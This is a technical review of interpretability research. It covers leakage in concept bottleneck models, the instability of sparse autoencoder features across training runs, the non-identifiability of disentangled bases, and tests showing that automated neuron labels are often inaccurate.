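| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Mammals and other animals | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The results on simple images support the title well. The concepts in these images give little information about the right answer, yet the bottleneck model was almost always right, and its accuracy collapsed once the penalty removed the leakage. On the ordinary photographs in CIFAR-10, the penalty removed only about a twentieth of the measured leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is hard when images vary a lot.

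Concept accuracy hardly changed. On birds, it was 96.3% for the bottleneck model and 95.8% for the strict one, so someone who checked only the labels would have had no reason to prefer the strict model, which leaked less.

The measure also depends on which properties the researchers leave out. With the mildest penalty, measured leakage on the drawn shapes fell to 2.5%, but the model still identified the shape every time, while the concepts alone allow an accuracy of about 30%. Its variables must still have contained the shape itself, which the researchers had not measured.

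### Routes around the labels

Many designers let extra information through on purpose, because a short list of concepts rarely contains everything a model needs. A concept embedding model, a design from 2022, does this by giving each concept a vector instead of a single score. For wings, for example, the model computes two vectors from the photograph, one for "has wings" and one for "has no wings", and passes on a mixture weighted by the probability of wings. Since both vectors come from the photograph, they can also contain information about the beak or the sky behind the bird. A person who corrects the concept swaps one vector for the other, which leaves this extra information available.

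On the robot-arm images, Almudévar and colleagues measured 43.2% leakage for concept embeddings, more than for an ordinary network with no concepts. On the drawn shapes, leakage was 15.8%, slightly below that of a plain bottleneck, so embeddings don't always leak more. But the vector under each label has directions with no names of their own, so the labelling problem arises again within each concept.

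Another way is a side channel, an unlabelled path from the input to the output that runs alongside the concepts. Steerling-8B has one in its residual and unnamed concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues combined a side channel with a restriction that lets the rest of the model predict each kind of clothing from only the concepts a designer has linked to it. The restriction removed the surplus accuracy, leaving the model at 57.1%, just below the 60% the concepts allow. Adding the side channel raised accuracy to 92.4%, against 92.7% for an ordinary network. The channel's values varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts don't distinguish, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify. So the model seems to have used the channel mainly for clothes that the concepts don't identify.

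It could also have ignored its concepts altogether. To discourage this, Kalampalikis and colleagues switch the whole channel off at random during training. They then calculate how much of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Suppose the concepts alone reduce the prediction error by 0.5, the channel alone by 0.7, and the two together by 0.8. The concepts add 0.5 if they come first and 0.1 if they come second, for an average of 0.3. The channel adds 0.7 or 0.3, for an average of 0.5. The concepts' share is

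0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375,

which is below the 0.5 that Kalampalikis and colleagues require. If the share is close to zero, correcting the concepts changes nothing.

However, this share counts anything that leaks through the concepts as part of their contribution. The clothing model with 91.2% accuracy has no side channel, so the concepts' share of its predictions would be 1, even though much of its accuracy comes from leakage.

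### How complete a list of concepts is

A side channel is unnecessary if the concepts are complete, meaning that to someone who already knows them, the input reveals nothing more about the answer. In symbols, I(Y; X | C) = 0, where X is the input, C the concepts and Y the answer. A simple score of completeness is the accuracy the concepts allow divided by the accuracy of an unrestricted network, after subtracting chance from both. With ten kinds of clothing, chance is 10%, and the eight concepts score

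(60 − 10) / (92.7 − 10) = 0.60.

This result depends heavily on whether one calculates it from true concepts or predicted ones. The bottleneck model's own scores give (91.2 − 10) / (92.7 − 10) = 0.98, so leakage makes a clearly incomplete list look complete.

Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, build a complete list of concepts for classifying texts. A small language model proposes topics, and the method scores each candidate concept by multiplying its importance to an existing classifier by how easily it can be detected in that classifier. The method starts with enough concepts to cover at least 99% of the texts. It then trains one version of the model with only the concepts and another with an added unlabelled channel. It keeps adding concepts until the channel no longer improves accuracy, then discards the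 channel.

Preferring concepts that are easy to detect is sensible, because Moreau and colleagues found that poorly detected ones leak more. But the stopping rule compares accuracies, and a model can reach the target accuracy through leakage as well as through a better list of concepts. Reaching the target therefore shows that the variables are sufficient for that accuracy, but not that the information described by their labels is.

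### The argument for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. In practice, concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that uses only the listed concepts will therefore be inaccurate, and few people will want it. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that critics who call leaky models uninterpretable rarely define the term precisely enough for anyone to test the claim.

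The proposal is to allow what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage. It requires a representation that splits into a part for each concept, which a person can correct, and a remainder. There are two conditions:

- Sufficiency: the remainder contains everything about the answer that the input reveals and the concepts don't.
- Localisation: the part for each concept tells the model as much about the answer as the true concept would, so that the concept's contribution isn't hidden in the remainder.

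To encourage this, training adds a loss that measures the model's error on the task when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones. Under certain assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. No comparable loss exists for localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected value directly is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere.

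The main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model had 500 unlabelled variables as well as the 22 labelled ones and was trained with the additional loss. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model trained to avoid leakage. The two models detected the concepts about equally well. The first model also became more accurate as the experimenters corrected its concepts.

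Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the two models' five largest weights for each species. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as two non-leaky models trained from different random starts (4.45). Without the additional loss, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model uses its concepts in much the same way as the non-leaky one, and asks why anyone would call only the non-leaky one interpretable.

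The experiment shows convincingly that a model can have a large unlabelled part and still respond well to corrections. The comparison of weights is less convincing, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The unlabelled variables presumably account for most of the rise from 47.6% to 73.3%, but the comparison barely reflects their contribution.

Espinosa Zarlenga also claims, it seems wrongly, that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. Such a model computes its answers from the concepts alone, so the concepts explain all of them, including the mistakes. An incomplete list may not determine the correct answer, but that limits the model's accuracy.

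The disagreement with Almudévar and colleagues is smaller than the two titles suggest. Localisation requires the labelled part to do what its label describes, and the best results in the defence come from a model that keeps its extra information in separate, unlabelled variables. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding an unlabelled variable in future work, so that the labelled ones hold only what their labels describe. Both positions lead to a model whose labels describe one part accurately and leave the rest undescribed. How acceptable that is depends on the use. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that hidden information can let a model rely on unfair shortcuts, but sets the concern aside because all neural networks have this problem. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model uses gender still has to address it.

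### Corrections that make the answer worse

In October 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga and four others published a follow-up that weakens the case, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026). It proves that the two conditions don't guarantee that correcting a concept helps. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency is as close to exact as one likes, a correction can increase the expected error by any amount.

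Suppose a model often fails to detect the black wings of crows in bright sunlight. Its unlabelled part might learn to mark sunny photographs, and the output layer might learn that "no black wings" together with this mark usually means a crow. If a person then corrects the concept to "black wings", the mark remains, so the output layer receives a combination that was rare in training and may give the wrong answer.

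The additional loss in the June defence covers only the case where someone has corrected every concept, but people will usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore tested the effect of correcting only some of the concepts. They drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts for the bird photographs and trained three models with unlabelled variables on each set. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders.

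Without any additional loss, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average task error by 0.0198. With the loss from the June defence, correcting them reduced the error by 0.0019, so the loss worked as intended. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error rose above its starting value at some point, and stopping there would have been worse than making no corrections.

Verghese and colleagues added another loss, which penalises the model only when correcting one more concept increases its error. If the error rises from 0.40 to 0.46, the penalty is 0.06. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average of the worst increases fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy on the birds stayed at about 78%.

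These increases are small, and an order counts as harmful if it raises the error at all, so the 91.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds. But the errors are averages over many photographs, so a correction could do much more harm to the prediction for a particular one. Harm was also greater when the concepts left more of the answer unexplained, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga recommends allowing leakage.

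### Accuracy with random concepts

A bottleneck model can classify accurately even when its concepts are wrong, although people often treat its accuracy as evidence for its labels. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a model that takes its concept scores from CLIP and classifies 75.8% of bird photographs correctly, with a concept accuracy of 24.4%. For a dataset of animals, the figures are 90.1% and 49.0%.

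Concepts can even be random. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, credit earlier work with noticing that randomly selected concepts become almost as accurate as carefully chosen ones when there are enough of them, and they explain why. In the first rotation example, the score of "club" was 2a + b, where a measures sport and b money. Choose two arbitrary variables,

r = a − b and s = a + 2b,

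and call them "cookery" and "weather". Their sum is 2a + b, so a model that adds "cookery" to "weather" gets every score exactly right.

The same holds in larger spaces. Srivastava and colleagues consider a representation with d entries and k concepts, each a random weighted sum of the entries. When an output layer that uses only the k concepts approximates one that uses the whole representation, the expected squared error is at most a constant times 1 − k/d. This bound falls steadily as k grows and reaches zero at k = d. *Language in a Bottle* uses about 10,000 concepts for the 200 bird species, far more than the roughly one thousand entries in a CLIP representation. With that many concepts, one would expect high accuracy whatever their names were.

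Srivastava and colleagues suggest limiting the number of concepts the output layer uses for each class, a number they call the "number of effective concepts". The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly when each class may use an average of five concepts. Their own model uses an object detector to check that the concepts are visible in the training images.

| Images and network | Random concepts | *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* | Srivastava and colleagues |
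|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

With the limit in place, meaningful concepts usually do much better than random ones, so accuracy becomes some evidence for the labels. The evidence is still weak, because in the last row random concepts beat label-free ones by 15 points and come within seven points of the best model.

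The limit also makes explanations more complete for people who look at only the few concepts that contribute most, as people tend to do. When Srivastava and colleagues kept just the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed, as did 81% of those from *Language in a Bottle*. In the model trained with the limit, 0.12% changed. For the first two models, an explanation that listed only those five concepts would have omitted much of what determined the answer.

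A more direct test of a label is to hide what it describes. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) masked the parts of a photograph that showed several of a hummingbird's labelled features. The model's scores for several of these concepts rose instead of falling, and it still named the species correctly. This is a single photograph, and the model may have recognised the bird from what remained visible. Even so, it reached the right answer without access to the features that its explanation would have listed.

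## Whether another basis would fit equally well

A label can pass every test of this kind and still belong to only one of several sets of directions that fit the model. If another set rebuilds the same representations and explains the same outputs equally well, there is as much reason to accept its labels. Statisticians call something identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possibility for it. For a labelled basis, the data are the model's representations, and the assumptions are the properties used to choose the directions, such as independence or sparsity.

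Uniqueness matters more for some uses of labels than for others. Someone who wants less text about sport can turn down any "sport" direction that works, even if other bases would have worked too. But someone who finds no deception feature in a dictionary and concludes that the model doesn't represent deception is assuming that no equally good dictionary has one. If the basis isn't unique, its labels give one description of the model, which may not match how the model represents the world.

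### A theorem about independent factors

Rotating the sport and money axes changed no output. Even if sport and money vary independently in the data, that isn't enough to identify the original axes, because other axes can vary independently too. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Research on disentanglement, which aims to learn variables that each follow one factor such as an object's size or colour, had relied on the hope of finding the right axes from the data.

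Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be two or more independent factors with a probability density. The theorem states that there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although almost everywhere, each entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. The proof constructs such functions. With two factors, say the size and brightness of an object, it goes as follows:

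1. Replace each value by its percentile. Both factors are now spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve. A cloud of such points is round, so it looks the same from every angle.
3. Rotate the axes, for example by 45 degrees. Because the cloud is round, the new coordinates are again independent and follow the same bell curve.
4. Convert the new coordinates back to percentiles, and then to the original units.

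An object at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness has bell-curve values of about 1 and 0. After the rotation, these become 0.71 and −0.71, or the 76th and 24th percentiles. The new factors are as independent as size and brightness were, but each is a mixture of the two.

Two programs can draw the same pictures, with the same frequencies, from different factors. One starts with size and brightness. The other starts with mixtures of the two, undoes the mixing, and then draws in the same way. A method given only the pictures therefore can't determine which program made them, and a representation that separates one program's factors must mix the other's. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even unlimited data wouldn't help.

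The theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may have more structure than independent factors. Locatello and colleagues therefore conclude that a method needs an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions, that suits the data. For example, if the factors are independent, don't follow bell curves, and combine only linearly, the classical method of independent component analysis can recover them. Supervision can also make the factors recoverable, even if it is as weak as knowing which pictures share a factor or the order of the frames in a video.

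To test whether the preferences of existing methods were good enough, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images with 50 random seeds for each setting. A seed determines the random numbers that training starts from. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the seed. The researchers also found no reliable way to tell, without labels, which runs had produced a well-separated representation.

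### What sparsity adds

Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few directions at a time, which can single out one set of axes among rotations that would otherwise fit equally well. Suppose one text is at (3, 0) on the sport and money axes and another is at (0, 4). The absolute values of their coordinates add up to 3 and 4. On axes turned by 45 degrees, they add up to 4.24 and 5.66. A sparsity penalty is therefore lower on the original axes, but only because each text is about one topic.

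*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this preference goes, using artificial representations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Four kinds of autoencoder were given the correct number of directions and the correct sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one matched only 3 of the 3,200.

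When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four autoencoders explained 71% of the variance. The top-k version recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. The data was designed to fit the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders, so the result is a strong reason not to treat good reconstruction as evidence for particular directions.

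### Different seeds, different features

Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, but researchers can repeat the autoencoder training and compare the results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two top-k autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the random seed.

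The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so an algorithm paired features across dictionaries to make their average similarity as high as possible. Each feature has two vectors, one that computes its activation and one that it adds to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if both vectors led to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1, and directions at right angles score 0). Only 42% of features were shared, and the figure was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

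Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of features found in a single dictionary. With nine seeds, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight. On average, language models wrote better labels for features that many runs shared, but some features that didn't reappear also had good labels. One, whose label scored 0.87 out of 1, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in the other dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to fragments of longer words. Someone who read only one of the two dictionaries would have had no reason to doubt the feature in it.

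Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a representation, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses. Their results differ from earlier ones, such as those of Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), who found their training runs robust across two seeds in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, and their own experiments also showed more overlap between seeds under those conditions.

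### Stable features and stable subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because they used a different model and smaller dictionaries, and compared only the reconstruction vectors.

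A feature is called stable here if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table compares four ways of making activations sparse. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and hierarchical top-k trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active features.

| Autoencoder | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
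|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical top-k | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The choice of autoencoder makes a large difference to stability, but the more stable ones explain less of the representation. A stable method also isn't necessarily correct, because it could find the same wrong directions every time. Top-k is the least stable method here, yet it recovered the most true directions in the artificial data. Longer training reduced its share of unstable features only to about 8%.

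Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable features matter less. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions, than removing a quarter as many stable features. The labels for unstable features more often described the surface of the text. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of labels for stable features. This is reassuring for someone who wants a general picture of the layer, but less so for a safety audit, because a feature active on very few texts has little effect on average losses even if those texts are the ones the auditor cares about.

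Their most interesting finding is that the unstable features together fill much the same part of the space in each run, even though their individual directions change. To show how this can happen, the researchers built an artificial example with 80 directions placed freely in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders recovered the same plane but found different directions within it.

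In a case like this, one could label the plane as a whole, as with the circle of weekdays. But the shared part of GPT-2's representation is far larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features span more than 450 dimensions, roughly 60% as many as the full space has, and a region of that size is too large to label usefully. The researchers also caution that they haven't shown that all instability arises this way.

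Newer training methods reduce the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several runs, removed duplicates, and used the features most likely to reappear to start a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. They also describe methods by other groups that tie directions to typical examples in the data, learn the features in a fixed order of importance, or train on text the model wrote itself. More reproducible labels are useful, but these methods produce them by adding preferences, and researchers still have to argue that those preferences suit the model.

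### How large a dictionary to use

The choice of dictionary size also creates ambiguity. Templeton and colleagues' larger dictionaries split their San Francisco feature into several. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that not all features in larger dictionaries are finer versions of those in smaller ones, so a researcher cannot treat the dictionaries simply as maps at different scales. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further, and they tested the last two properties.

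One test of whether a dictionary is complete is to add a feature to it from a larger one. If the reconstruction improves, the new feature contains something the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the two dictionaries already overlap there, and the feature has to replace its counterparts instead. Small dictionaries miss some things altogether. In a comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller, including one for the phrase "make sure".

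But large dictionaries also merge concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every combination with six features, two of which are active at a time. A large one can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. As with the transfer-fee feature in the earlier example, one feature for the combination incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate ones. The penalty therefore favours combined features, which don't show that blue squares and blue circles share a colour.

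Leask and colleagues looked for merged features in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 directions and used about four to rebuild each original one. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only the labels of the parts picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

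The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" isn't just the sum of these parts. The model may well use both a single direction for Einstein and the broader ones. Leask and colleagues don't know whether canonical features exist, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. That is sensible advice, but it means the concepts one finds depend partly on the size one chose.

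### Untrained models and random directions

If the right basis is easier to describe, labelling scores could help to choose between bases. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random ones, so that the models contained nothing learned to explain. They then trained top-k autoencoders on both the trained and random versions, had a language model label 100 features from each, and scored the labels with fuzzing, which tests whether a label identifies the tokens that activate a feature.

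The scores were often similar, especially in the larger models. They fell to about chance in a control where every word had a new random vector each time it occurred. This difference explains much of the result, because a network with random weights still gives the same word a similar representation each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for it. For example, one feature in an untrained model was active on the word "papers", and its label correctly described the text even though the feature was not learned.

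Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but in random models it stayed low. They don't conclude that trained models lack meaningful features. Gerasimov and colleagues' test also distinguishes trained models from random ones, because few features of a randomly weighted GPT-2 reappear across seeds. Researchers can therefore detect the problem with these tests, but not from average labelling scores.

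Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They froze one part of it at its random starting values, either the directions it adds to the reconstruction or the weights that compute its activations, and trained the rest. In a looser version, the directions could change as long as their cosine similarity with their starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. The table gives their main comparisons.

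| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures are less damaging than they look, because the looser baseline, which performs best overall, isn't very random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any target at right angles to that start. In a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions have a similarity near zero, a similarity of 0.6 represents a lot of learning. The strict baselines did clearly worse on some tests. With fixed random directions, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. But on the detection test, fixed random directions scored 0.70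 in one comparison, the same as the trained version.

That last result is the most damaging to the detection test. Among 73,728 features, some will match almost any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders, which seems right. If bases with random parts can pass a test, passing it gives little reason to prefer one basis over another.

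### A theory of what the directions should be

All these searches lack an independent account of what the right answer would look like. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, propose one. They assume that hidden concepts, such as tense or topic, generate both a text x and the token that follows it, and that each concept z_i takes one of a limited number of values. Under three conditions, they prove that a language model's final representation is approximately

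f(x) ≈ A·(log p(z₁|x), …, log p(z_ℓ|x)) + b,

where each log p(z_i|x) stands for a list with one entry per value of the concept, A is a fixed table of weights and b a fixed vector. In words, the representation is a weighted sum of how probable each concept value is, on a logarithmic scale. The logarithms make sense because a model's scores are themselves logarithms of token probabilities, up to a constant.

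The conditions are:

- The output weights of different tokens vary enough to cover every dimension of the representation.
- The text almost completely determines the concepts behind it.
- The probabilities of the concepts differ very little from one next token to another.

The first condition is easy to accept, but the second fails for ambiguous texts. The third is stricter than it sounds because it concerns all the concepts together. If past tense has a probability of 95% when the next word is "walked" and 5% when it is "walks", the two distributions differ by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the theorem requires this difference to approach zero. Liu and colleagues defend the condition by saying that each token involves only a few concepts, but one concept is enough to violate it.

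Even if the conditions hold, the theorem establishes only that a table A exists. The basis isn't unique, because many combinations of tables and concept values give the same representations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and choose among the combinations by preferring sparsity, as sparse autoencoders do. They apply this preference to the probabilities rather than their logarithms, because a log probability of zero means that a concept value is certain, not absent. They also concede that limited data and imperfect training often violate the assumptions under which sparsity guarantees a unique answer.

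The method seems to work somewhat better than sparse autoencoders in practice. Liu and colleagues separately estimated 27 concepts from pairs of texts that differ in only one respect. Across several small language models, the features of their best version correlated with these estimates at about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the differences were not statistically significant. The main contribution is probably the definition, because it specifies a quantity to recover, so researchers' claims to have recovered it can be shown to be wrong.

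### Whether supervision settles the matter

Annotating every concept, as in the knee model, rules out rotations of the basis. Supervising only the final answer constrains the basis less, because a model can get the answer right with the wrong concepts. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

Suppose a network assigns a number to each of two pictures of handwritten digits, reading both in the same way, and adds the numbers. The vocabulary and the rule are fixed, but the training data give only the correct sums for three pairs of digits: 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3. All three columns of readings below give the correct sums of 5, 5 and 4.

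| Digit in the picture | Correct reading | Swapped reading | Merged reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Testing on a new pair might not expose the error. For 2 and 4, the swapped reading gives 4 + 2 and the merged one gives 3 + 3, which both equal the correct sum, 6. For 1 and 2, they give 7 and 5 instead of 3. Both readings fit the training data because every training pair combines a digit from {1, 2} with one from {3, 4}, so the network can add any amount to its readings of the first group and subtract the same amount from those of the second without changing the sums.

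This freedom disappears if the data also include two pictures of a 1 with the sum 2, because the network then has to read 1 as 1, and the other three readings follow. Labelling a single digit directly would have the same effect. So supervision can determine the readings, but how much is needed depends on which combinations the data contain, not just on the number of examples.

The swapped reading is also perfectly disentangled, since each number depends only on the digit in its own picture. Marconato and colleagues therefore consider disentanglement insufficient for interpretability and also require the variables to match the reader's concepts.

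Another basis can also fit equally well when every concept is annotated. If two concepts always occur together in the training data, their labels are identical, and a variable named after one can respond to the other without increasing the concept loss. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a variable named after a beak shape could match its labels by detecting the species. Labels can rule out other names for the variables only if the concepts vary separately in the data.

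### Two explanations of one network

The same problem affects explanations of how a network computes something. For example, a network with two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has two neurons, ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), and its output is the first minus twice the second.

| Inputs that are on | First neuron | Second neuron | First minus second | Output |
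|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation uses the neurons themselves as variables. The network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are. Another explanation uses a variable equal to the difference between the neurons, which is 1 when at least one input is on. The output is then "at least one" minus "both". The two explanations are the same sum written in different bases, so they make the same predictions for every input and for every change to the neurons. Someone could prefer the first because it names actual neurons, but that criterion doesn't come from the experiments.

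Méloux and others (2025) studied whether mechanistic explanations are unique, using networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and several algorithms could match the same network. They also suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network does and helps people control it.

Madsen and colleagues cite this work in arguing that tools applied after training explain a model that was not trained to support those explanations. Training on annotations reduces the freedom in choosing directions for the concepts it covers. But Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts have no annotations to fix their directions, so anyone who names them later will face the same ambiguity as with a sparse autoencoder.

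## Whether the names are accurate

A label can be wrong even when nobody disputes the direction itself. Labelling a direction "sport" can mean that texts about sport activate it, or that activating it makes the model write about sport. Either claim can be true without the other, and most tests check only the first.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the data

Researchers usually name a neuron by reading the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this on the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The sentences that most activated neuron 221 varied with the source of the text. In Quora questions, they were questions about what a song means. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date, and in novels, they described characters taking something out, such as a business card from a pocket.

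To find out how common this is, pairs of annotators read lists of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random or because they produced the strongest activations. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 14% of the lists of randomly chosen sentences, but also in 82% of the lists for random directions. Across four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. The patterns were present in the sentences, but they were poor evidence of what the neuron represents.

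Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons why the same direction can seem to represent different concepts in different collections of text. Each collection occupies its own region of the representation space, so the most extreme sentences along a direction differ between collections. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the ones furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The rotated variable u, which was sport plus money, would likewise look like "sport" on the sports pages and "money" on the business pages.

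BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning. Within one collection, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily as a given neuron's activation increased in 23–30% of cases, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend appeared in all four collections in only 1.9% of cases, still far more than chance would produce. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that using varied text reduces the illusion, especially for neurons that predict one particular next word, but concedes that it could return if a neuron's strongest examples all came from one kind of text.

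### Testing labels on new sentences

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 labels with scores of at least 0.8 out of 1, so these were among the best. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing things the label covers, and they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. They then calculated two figures:

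- Precision is the share of cases covered by the label in which the neuron is active. The average was 0.64.
- Recall is the share of cases activating the neuron that the label covers. The average was 0.50.

The neurons were inactive in about a third of the cases where their labels predicted activity, and the labels missed half of the cases where the neurons were active. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday. The original scores didn't help identify the better labels, since their correlation with the new results was −0.1. Every label in the sample had a high score, which makes the weak correlation less surprising.

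The second claim did worse. Huang and colleagues grouped neurons by concept, such as numbers or locations, and used the swap test described earlier. In a prompt about the capital of Canada, for example, they would replace the values of the "location" neurons with those from a prompt about another country and check whether the answer changed to match. Neurons chosen by their labels usually had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, and only those labelled for numbers had more.

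Neurons chosen because their activity closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. The layers therefore contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels didn't identify them. The researchers also found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer, so part of the problem is that a single neuron is too small a unit to label.

The labels can also be vague or ambiguous. For example, it's unclear whether a question mark should activate a neuron labelled "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations, though fewer people could read them.

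### How a wrong label gets a high score

The labels had scored well partly because each score came from only ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". The test exposes the mistake only if one of the five random excerpts mentions 2001. If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of exposing it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

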